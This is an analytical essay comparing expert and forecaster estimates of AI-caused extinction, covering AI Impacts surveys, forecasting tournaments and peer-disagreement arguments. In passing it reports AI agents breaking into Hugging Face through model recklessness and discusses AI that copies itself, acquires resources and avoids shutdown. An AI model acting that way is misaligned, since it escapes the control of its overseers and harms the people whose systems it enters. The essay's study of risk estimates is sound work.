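In 2022 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI put the chance that everyone would be dead within ten years at one in a million. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted this estimate in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, when Achiam was the company's head of mission alignment. Hubinger's estimate for the decade from 2026 is at least 100,000 times as high. Both could be right only if nearly all the danger falls after 2032, when Achiam's ten years end, so they almost certainly disagree.

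Achiam said only that the chance within a hundred years was "much less than 100%", which could mean 1% or 50%. Quoting only his one-in-a-million estimate makes him sound less worried than he is. He has called extinction risk real, though unlikely, and described optimism of the "LeCun said so" kind as "jarring and indefensible".

His doubts are about capability and motive. In 2023 he wrote that a very sudden leap in AI's abilities was extremely unlikely and "largely ruled out on physical grounds". He also questioned instrumental convergence. For every goal of the form "make X happen", he pointed out, there are others like "make X happen by taking these particular steps". An AI with the first kind of goal may find power useful, but the second kind already specifies the steps to take. If harmless goals vastly outnumber dangerous ones, a small error in training will almost never produce an AI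 that seeks power.

Achiam complained that nobody knows whether harmless goals outnumber dangerous ones, and that worried researchers treat the matter as settled. Mowshowitz thinks common sense settles most of it, since people spend much of their lives pursuing things they want only as a means to something else. Counting the possible goals also doesn't help much, because training doesn't select among them at random. Companies want agents that work out for themselves how to reach a result, and that favours open-ended goals.

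Uncertainty about whether advanced AI will seek power cannot explain Achiam's estimate of one in a million. If nobody knows, the sensible probability is somewhere in the middle, perhaps 30% or 50%, so nearly all of his confidence had to come from elsewhere, presumably from his view of how fast AI would advance. Mowshowitz objects that the figure leaves almost no room for error. Even if Achiam were 99.9% sure of his whole picture, and that picture implied no risk, a 1% risk in the remaining 0.1% of cases would bring the total to one in 100,000, ten times his estimate.

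Achiam also seems to have less reason now to expect a long wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI as capable as people at most intellectual work. In August 2026, he told Theo Jaffee that society may already have crossed that threshold. Achiam and Jaffee (2026) add in *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* that the biggest changes may still arrive gradually. Anyone who gave a tiny estimate of extinction risk in 2022 because AGI looked more than ten years away should have raised it since.

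Achiam thinks there is market demand for giving AI power, so he doesn't rely on people withholding it. He wants engineers to set limits for each kind of decision, such as how much computing power an AI may assign to its own retraining. In 2021 he thought the safety practices of other engineering fields would be enough. He accepts that people might ask an obedient AI to solve a scientific problem and then use the answer to build a weapon that kills everyone. He mostly disputes forecasts of a sudden, deliberate massacre, and once wrote that anyone who gives a 5–10% or higher chance of AGI "immediately and intentionally" killing everyone is not thinking clearly.

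### Optimists inside the labs

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, published *You will be OK* (2026) to encourage young people frightened of AI. He is hopeful but didn't claim the risk is low. He described himself as "deeply unsure" of his predictions and urged readers to make companies, including his own, prepare for the worst. One reader complained that labs select for extreme optimism. Another agreed, and said this made it more striking that so many well-informed staff, including Barak, are deeply concerned. Lambert thinks lab culture has the opposite effect, especially at Anthropic, where he finds people working with "a religious energy", but nobody has measured either effect.

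In 2019, Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student and later a member of Google DeepMind's safety team, put the chance that AI would be safe at about 90%, even without extra effort from people who worry about the long-term future. The remaining 10% or so is well above Achiam's figure, but it covers more than extinction. Shah was optimistic mainly because he expected AI to develop fairly gradually and researchers to fix problems as they appeared.

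The main objection to this hope, made in a reply to Barak's 2025 post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, is that developers can safely test an AI only while it has no realistic chance of killing everyone. A misaligned AI that does have the chance may behave differently, and a failed test could then be fatal. Gradual progress helps only if the faults in weaker systems resemble those in stronger ones. The break-ins of 2026 are mildly encouraging because they exposed recklessness in models that could not yet do irreparable harm, but it is still unknown whether the fixes will carry over to much more capable models.

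Anthropic has had optimists too. Chris Olah, a co-founder, wrote on LessWrong in 2023 that some of his colleagues were very pessimistic and others optimistic, and that they debated the question a lot. He declined to give an official estimate, but thought the company's views averaged out near "a uniform prior over possibilities", meaning that all are about equally likely. He saw plausible arguments pointing in many directions and no real empirical evidence. He also reported broad agreement that the whole range deserved to be taken seriously.

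The average risk over such a range is not low. If alignment is equally likely to be easy, hard or almost impossible, and the risk of disaster is 1%, 20% or 90% accordingly, the average risk is 37%. Someone sure that alignment is easy would say 1%, and could work happily with a colleague who says 90%. Olah's account is useful because mainly the worried staff spoke up in September 2026. But it is three years old, and Anthropic now has some of the evidence he said was missing, including its own finding that recklessness in its models contributed to the break-ins.

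## Surveys of AI researchers and safety leaders

Olah could give only his impression of his colleagues' views, and the lab staff who spoke up in September 2026 were volunteers. A survey depends less on who wants to speak, because its organisers decide whom to ask. The longest-running survey is by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, but did not publish the 2024 results until September 2026.

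AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the 2024 respondents as people who had published at top AI venues, mostly conferences. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that more than half of them gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". He adds that most were academics with no company affiliation, and that 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

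A researcher who puts the risk at 10% is therefore not unusual. But the survey doesn't show that most researchers agree with Hubinger, whose estimate was for the death of every human by 2036. A researcher could give a 12% chance to a permanent loss of control at some point, but only 0.1% to extinction by 2036. She would belong to this majority, yet Hubinger's estimate of extinction would be at least a hundred times hers.

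Alexander thinks the numbers would probably be higher today. He may well be right, since the respondents answered before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and before AI began to speed up AI research noticeably. But the earlier editions give some reason for doubt, because the median was 5% in 2016 and still 5% on most of the questions in 2023, although AI had changed enormously in between.

| Edition | Respondents | Median on each question about extinction or similar outcomes | Share giving at least 10% |
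|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 5%, 5%, 10% | 48% on one question |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5%, 5%, 10%, 5% | 38–51%, depending on the question |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% or more, on the result Alexander quotes | Over half |

### How the wording moves the median

In 2023 each respondent received one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the wording:

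- The general version asked for the probability that "future AI advances" cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%.
- Another version asked about the same outcome, but only if it came from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median was 10%.
- A third version was the same as the general one except that it added "within the next 100 years". The median was 5%.

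These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could ruin humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since hundreds of people answered each version. More likely, naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine, and people tend to judge what they can easily imagine as more probable.

AI Impacts cautiously concludes from the three versions that the typical researcher believes the risk is at least 5%, because anyone who puts it at 5% within a century should put it at 5% or more over all time. The same reasoning would raise the minimum to 10% if applied to the question about control. But the people who received the general question, which covers every cause and every century, said 5%. Grace accepts that researchers' predictions are often inconsistent in this way, and asks readers to treat them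 as rough estimates.

The jump in the median from 5% to 10% also looks bigger than it is. People like round numbers, so many answer exactly 5% or 10% and few answer 7%. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", and the median was 5%. If another 3% of respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled, even though almost all the answers would have stayed the same.

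For this reason, the 2024 result may not be a real increase. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question. Alexander's "over half" would mean that researchers became considerably more worried within a year if it refers to the wording that produced 38%, but that almost nothing changed if it refers to the wording that produced 51%.

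The same detail weakens Nolan's comparison of Hubinger's estimate with a 10% figure from 2022. AI Impacts asked three questions about outcomes of this kind that year, and only one had a median answer of 10%. Hubinger's estimate was at least twice the median for each of the other two.

A different choice of event can change a survey's result even more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study, in which experts could revise their answers between rounds. In late 2025, its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks from AI each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing special was done. These probabilities are higher than 5% over all time, but they are for much less severe events. The study's examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100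 billion, and a disaster that killed a million people would leave 99.99% of humanity alive.

The format of the answer may also affect the estimates. In a 2023 experiment that Grace discusses, Karger and his colleagues first told people the odds of some unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than when people gave percentages. If AI researchers' answers fell by the same factor, a median of 5% would become about 1 in 20 million.

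Grace doubts that researchers who answered 5% meant a tiny number. Someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% would naturally type 0% or 1%, not 5%, and researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers than the rest. That is a good reply, but a weaker defence of 5% itself. Mentioning lightning may have lowered people's answers, but asking for a percentage may equally raise them, and the experiment can't show which answer is closer to the truth.

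### Why the mean is three times the median

The median answer to the 2023 version with the hundred-year limit was 5%, but the mean was 14.4%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the general version.

Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 70%. The median is 5% and the mean is 14.4%. Nearly half of that mean comes from the researcher who answered 70%. If she lowered her estimate to 20%, the mean would fall to 9.4% and the median would stay at 5%. Because nobody can answer less than 0%, unworried researchers can't pull the mean down as far as a few very worried ones can pull it up.

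The spread of answers is more informative to an outsider than either figure. In 2022 a quarter of respondents answered 0% to the question about extremely bad outcomes, while almost half answered 10% or more. Many researchers therefore gave answers close to LeCun's, and many gave answers close to Amodei's 10–25%. Yudkowsky's estimate of over 90% would be far above most of the answers.

Many individual researchers are also unsure whether the outcome will be good or bad, so dividing the field into doomers and optimists misrepresents them. Grace and colleagues found that 59% of the respondents who leaned towards expecting a bad outcome still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

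### Who received an invitation, and who replied

For the 2023 edition of its survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published at five large conferences or in one leading journal. This is a fairly objective way to choose a sample, because nobody at AI Impacts decided who counted as an expert. But in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose researchers might be more worried about discrimination than about extinction. It also leaves out lab staff who publish little, which is a serious gap when judging what people inside the labs believe.

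Only 15% of those invited took part, and the other 85% could hold quite different views. For example, people who fear AI might have been more likely to respond.

About half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. If only 30% of all 20,000 researchers held that view, they must have been more than twice as likely to reply as the others, with a response rate of 25% compared with about 11%.

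Grace gives several reasons for thinking that this didn't happen. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents received a payment, typically $50, which gave unworried people a reason to reply too. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit when extinction came up. The differences in response rate that she could measure were less than twofold. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate, and people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates at 84% of it. The Asian group gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate made the result slightly too low.

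Her best check is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of machines smarter than people. These respondents are unlikely to have joined the survey to warn about them. Only about 10% of all respondents had a particular interest in the subject, so committed safety researchers can't have produced the overall median.

This check removes one reason to distrust the survey, but it adds a reason not to treat the survey as expert evidence about the size of the risk. If people who have hardly thought about the risk give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may not reflect much knowledge of AI. Perhaps 5% is what an educated person says about any event that seems unlikely but not ridiculous.

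Some researchers decline to take part in surveys because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in 2023 and declined. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who didn't want to take part to say why, and two of the twelve who answered mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. A very small informal poll suggested that opinions might account for about 10% of refusals, though Grace thinks this unlikely.

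Even if 10% of nonrespondents had stayed away on principle, the result would not change much. Of every 100 people invited, 85 did not take part, so this group would number 8.5. If all of them put the risk at 0%, and the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents, the share putting the risk at 5% or more would fall from 50% to about 46%.

The 2024 survey is more vulnerable to bias than the 2023 one. It had 1,580 participants, and Grace mentions tens of thousands of non-respondents, so the response rate can hardly have been above 8%, about half the 2023 rate. The checks for bias she describes mostly use the 2023 data.

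### Objections to asking at all

Dietterich complained that many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that can outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. This is a reasonable objection to those questions, but none of the three versions of the extinction question contains the assumption, so a researcher who thinks such machines are impossible could answer 0%.

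Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without saying how extinction would come about. Marcus made much the same point about Hubinger. A vague question lets each respondent picture a different disaster. However, one version of the survey question named a cause, loss of control, and its median answer was twice as high, which is limited evidence that vagueness does not inflate the answers.

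Other critics objected that several of AI Impacts' funders support effective altruism, the movement that LeCun blames for Amodei's fears. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs are more varied than people think. In the *FAQ* she adds that much of the money raised for the survey goes to the respondents, to make the sample less biased. Funders could still have influenced which questions the survey asks, though it is harder to see how they could have influenced thousands of researchers' answers.

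The most damaging criticism comes from Dietterich, who doubts that most respondents analyse the question carefully before they answer, and nobody asks them to justify their numbers. Grace largely accepts this and agrees that the forecasts are not very reliable. She defends the survey by pointing out that people used to say nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and that it proved them wrong. She is right, since even a rough survey can show that some of them do worry.

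She also concedes that the answers don't show how much of the 5% or 10% is literal extinction, because the question combines it with disempowerment. Some respondents commented that they had other disasters in mind, and she thinks extinction's share may be low. If it were a fifth, a median of 10% would mean about a 2% chance that AI ever kills everyone.

A University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers took a different approach and seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. Karanam reports on it in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. Grace points out that its response rate was only 4%. The two surveys may not conflict, because a researcher can put the risk of disaster at 5% and still spend her time worrying about misinformation, which she considers certain. In the AI Impacts survey, too, more than half of the respondents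 thought that misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern.

### The people who work on the danger

People who lead work on AI safety give much higher estimates. In February 2026, before the invitation-only Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked participants to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

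The lowest answer was 5%. The least worried person in the room was therefore about as worried as the typical AI researcher in 2023.

As in the larger survey, extinction may be the smaller part of the risk. One participant put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which the participant thought might not make the future bad. Another considered full extinction "fairly hard" and expected it mostly from indirect effects, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed.

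Rob Bensinger, a co-author of *The Problem*, found similar levels of concern in 2021, when he sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, including staff of OpenAI and DeepMind. Forty-four replied. The first question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because of too little research on technical safety, and the median answer was 20%. The second asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended, and the median was 30%. One reader of *Existential risk from AI survey results* compared these answers with about 15 earlier estimates and was surprised that they ranked roughly fourth highest.

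Amodei's and Christiano's figures are high for AI researchers but ordinary for safety leaders, so whether they are typical of expert opinion depends on which group counts as the experts.

The case for giving more weight to the safety leaders' forecasts is that they have studied the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's example of the coffee robot. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. The survey can't show whether learning about these ideas makes people worry or whether people who already worry seek them out.

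The case against treating safety researchers' higher estimates as a product of expertise is that worry brought many of them into the field. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 young researchers, 100 put the risk at 30% and 900 put it at 2%, for an average of 4.8%. If half of the worried researchers and 2% of the others take jobs in AI safety, the field gains 50 worried people and 18 unworried ones, whose average is about 23%. The gap between 5% and 23% could be mistaken for an effect of expertise, but in this example it comes entirely from who chose to join the field.

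Invitations add to the effect. One critic of the February survey complained that the organisers invite people partly because they share certain ideas, give them memos that argue for those ideas, and then report what the leaders of the field agree on. An organiser replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the memos, which is a fair point about the memos but doesn't address the invitations.

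A survey at Harvard shows that attendance alone can strongly select for people who are concerned about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience at a public event on the subject, using a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event began, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%, well above the safety leaders' average. The wording differed slightly from the original, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that the audience knew more about the risk than people who work on it full time.

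Safety leaders could still be right even if they chose the field because they already feared extinction, and their opinions still deserve more weight than a non-specialist's. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A change of mind would be more useful evidence, such as a researcher who put the probability of extinction at 2% when joining a safety team and now puts it at 25%, or the reverse.

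### What nobody has asked the labs

None of these surveys reports separate views on extinction for senior and junior staff at the frontier labs. AI Impacts compared industry with academia in 2023, and both groups had medians of at least 5%, but "industry" covers many companies that don't build frontier models. Mitchell suspects that the survey mostly reaches junior people, because they have less email to deal with. Bensinger's sample included lab staff, but far too few to divide by seniority. Marks's remark that senior people worry more therefore remains untested. Alexander's claim that experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside is also untested, because a survey made up mostly of academics can't compare the two.

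In August and September 2025, interviewers spoke to 25 leading researchers from universities and labs including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Their answers show what they worry about, but not how likely they think extinction is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development, which is also an opinion about policy rather than a forecast of extinction.

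The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* draws on the right population, with 1,171 signatories from frontier companies, but a petition doesn't count people who read it and disagreed.

To survey a representative sample of lab staff, an outside organisation would need complete staff lists from several labs, from which it would draw people at random within each rank and kind of work. It would ask them for the probability that every human will be dead because of AI by 2030, 2036 and 2100, and separately for the probability that humanity is disempowered but survives. It would also ask what they would have answered on the day they joined. Memory is unreliable, but this would give a rough indication of whether the job changed their minds.

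Anonymity would be the hardest part. A lab has only one chief scientist, so publishing his answer would identify him. The organisers would have to combine answers from several companies and publish results only for reasonably large groups. They would also need large groups to compare junior and senior staff. If 40% of junior staff and 55% of senior staff gave extinction by 2036 a probability of at least 10%, the survey would need about 170 answers from each rank to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Perhaps no single lab has that many senior researchers willing to reply, so competing labs would have to give the same survey access to their staff lists.

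## Why forecasters stay apart, and how to combine their numbers

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute organised a tournament in which forecasters, unlike people answering a survey, had to defend their numbers to others who disagreed. It brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about politics and economics, mostly up to two years ahead). From June to October they forecast the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes, and tried to change one another's minds.

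The organisers needed incentives for questions that nobody can settle for decades, so for dates after 2030 they scored forecasters on how closely they guessed the others' answers. Karger and colleagues had recommended this method, called Reciprocal Scoring, for existential risks that March. The institute also gave prizes for written explanations that helped other people forecast well. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes four stages in which participants refined their forecasts in teams.

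The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median forecasts for AI, counting only the 30 or so AI specialists as experts.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
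| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts thought extinction by 2100 was eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, but their estimate of 1.1% by 2050 is still about a ninth of the minimum Hubinger gave for 2036. The experts might give a higher estimate today, since the tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out.

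"Expert" was a loose label. In an account quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, said he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a fraction of the participants. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may therefore have been more worried than most AI specialists.

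Few people changed their minds, despite the prizes for persuasion. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high, so the two groups mostly disagree about what happens after such AI exists, rather than about whether it will arrive by 2070.

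General outlook probably matters too, because participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for nuclear weapons and disease. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that the stalemate, which would be puzzling among ideal reasoners, makes sense if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result will soon prove them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

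The people who were best at guessing others' answers, as measured by reciprocal score, gave lower risks. Among the top fifth, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts. This is weak support for the low figures, because predicting what other people think about AI is a different skill from predicting what AI will do. The expert median also comes from only five people, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better overall because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who talk to one another a lot.

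### Eight weeks of argument

One complaint about the tournament was that participants had to spread their effort over dozens of questions, and that many had barely encountered the arguments about AI before. The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and a single subject, AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this second project, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

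Eleven of the 22 participants, nine superforecasters and two experts, were sceptics who had all put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended some of them.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century in history. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with an opponent in which each tried to summarise the other's view. The sceptics could also question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

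All the forecasters estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. They counted either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A rich world of billions of people under AI control would not count.

| Group | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | Median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
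| Sceptics | Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics | Range | 0.0000001–3% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | Median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned | Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned | Range | 4–65% | 2.4–55% |

At the end, the median concerned participant still gave a figure about 170 times the median sceptic's. The discussions explain little of even the small convergence that occurred. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited policy, saying that governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them, which is why their median rose while their mean fell.

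Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The difficulty of killing the last few survivors doesn't explain it either, because the two sides also disagreed about the chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptical group's was 1%.

Opponents in other fields don't reliably converge either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

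The participants and organisers also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers might narrow the disagreement, that would resolve by 2030. From about 250 ideas, they tested 33 with ten-minute forecasts and four in more depth. The crux that would bring the two sides closest together was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median pair of opponents were 22.7 percentage points apart, and their forecasts implied that learning the answer would reduce the gap to 21.5 points on average, or by about 5%.

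Part of the reason is arithmetical. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person at 25% who sees a 20% chance that some event happens by 2030. If it does, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. Either answer would move her, but

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%,

so she has already allowed for both. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* draws the general lesson that people who knew of a question likely to bring them together would already disagree less.

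The concerned group mostly wanted evidence about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics wanted evidence about lethal technologies and AI that visibly seeks power. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of danger would shift their views. The break-ins of 2026 were demonstrations of roughly this kind, so somebody should ask the same eleven sceptics for their forecasts again.

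### Closer over a thousand years

Both groups expected AI to become highly capable. The sceptics gave a median 90% chance that AI will surpass people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed far more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

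The groups nearly agree on the chance that AI leads to at least one of several bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptical group's was 30%. A superforecaster who puts the risk by 2100 at 0.12% may therefore still think there is almost a one-in-three chance that AI eventually turns out very badly. The agreement isn't specifically about extinction, because the question covered more kinds of disaster as well as more time. The medians can't show how much each change contributed to the agreement.

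The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after a more intelligent species, humans, reached their continents. One reader of the institute's summary argued that concerned people have to rely on theory because they are predicting a break with the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument is probably not good enough if it can't persuade a group of proven forecasters. This objection is serious if superforecasters are good judges of AI.

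The evidence so far is mixed. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found the experts and superforecasters almost equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On four tests of AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and the experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to one of those results, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't underestimating technology in general.

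These errors weaken the superforecasters' low figure a little, since they said they would worry more if general AI came early, though even then they put the risk at 1%. The institute also found no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about extinction, so neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it.

### What to do about an equally good opponent

Philosophers use the term "epistemic peer" for an opponent who has the same evidence and is equally good at judging it. David Christensen gives the example of two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43 and the other gets $45, and in the past both have been right equally often. Each should think that the other is as likely to be right as she is, so neither can reasonably insist on her own answer.

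Adam Elga defends this as the equal-weight view. Before the bill arrived, each friend would have said that if they disagreed, either was equally likely to have made the mistake. Having one of the answers herself gives her no reason to change her mind. The simplest way to apply the view to probabilities is to average them, so a researcher at 20% and a peer at 0.12% would both move to about 10%.

Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference ignores what the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence on AI, correctly assessed, supports a 2% chance of extinction. One person reasons well and says 2%, while her peer makes a mistake and says 20%. If they split the difference, both end up at 11%, and the mistake counts as much as the good reasoning. Kelly thinks the original evidence still matters alongside the disagreement, so the person who assessed it correctly may move less.

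Kelly seems right about which of the two has the better-supported belief. But each thinks they are the one who reasoned well, so his view gives them little help in finding out who did. They can follow the equal-weight view without knowing this, but then the person who was right will sometimes abandon a good answer.

Elga's view is less demanding than it looks, because he accepts that in messy disputes, such as the one over abortion, opponents disagree about so many related matters that neither considers the other a peer. The two camps in the institute's study disagree about theory, how fast history moves and how well society responds to danger, so each could dismiss the other and keep its own forecast. Elga's exception makes it too easy to ignore critics. A fairer test of whether someone is a peer would use a record that neither side disputes, and on the tournament's first 38 questions the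 experts and superforecasters did equally well.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they begin with identical probabilities and have common knowledge of one another's rationality and current estimates. The usual objection to applying the theorem to real disputes is that people may not begin with the same probabilities. For example, a sceptic who bases a starting probability on slow change and a researcher who bases one on extinct mammals do not meet this condition.

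Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says he partly gave way. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and the tournament troubled him because the participants had good records and no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Giving the AI experts' 3% the same weight as his own estimate would have taken him to 18%. He went only to 20–25%, because he found the sceptical arguments that McCluskey had met in the tournament poor. Kelly would accept that as a reason to move less than halfway. Alexander also joked that by disagreeing with the experts and superforecasters he was following their example, since they had refused to defer to each other.

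### Hinton's two figures

Geoffrey Hinton deferred to others much more. In a 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, he said he actually thought the existential threat was above 50%, but that he doesn't give that figure "because there are other people who think it's less". Taking account of "the opinions of everybody I know", he thought 10–20% was plausible.

Hinton therefore has two estimates of the risk. His own is more than 50%, but he considers a much lower figure more plausible once he allows for other people's views. The public usually hears the lower figure, but If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, quotes only the higher one.

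Hinton must have given his own opinion less than half the weight, because half of 50% is 25%, which is above the top of his range even if everyone else he knew had said zero. If his own figure was 55% and his acquaintances averaged 5%, an answer of 15% would mean he gave it one-fifth of the weight. Someone with several peers would get roughly that weight under the equal-weight view, though Hinton never described any calculation.

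Sources differ on which event the 10–20% refers to. TechSpot quotes it as the chance that AI systems "will take over". The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives it as the chance of human extinction within three decades. On BBC *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026, the day after Hubinger's post, Hinton called 10% a not unreasonable estimate, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, 2026). He said nobody really knew how to estimate the risk, but that it would be silly to put it at only 1%.

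In October Hinton returned to 10–20%, this time for the coming decades, in a *Guardian* interview that ifeng also reported. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had complained that the number had no basis in science or research. Hinton answered that he wasn't making a prediction but wanted people to understand that something extremely serious could happen. He said that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning.

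Huang's point about the number largely stands after this reply, but so does the warning. Hinton's range is good evidence that a very well-informed scientist takes extinction seriously after listening to people who don't, but it does little to establish that the risk is 15% rather than 5% or 40%.

### Five estimates and three averages

An outsider who hears several estimates may want to pool them. If five forecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, the mean is 18.0% and the median is 10%.

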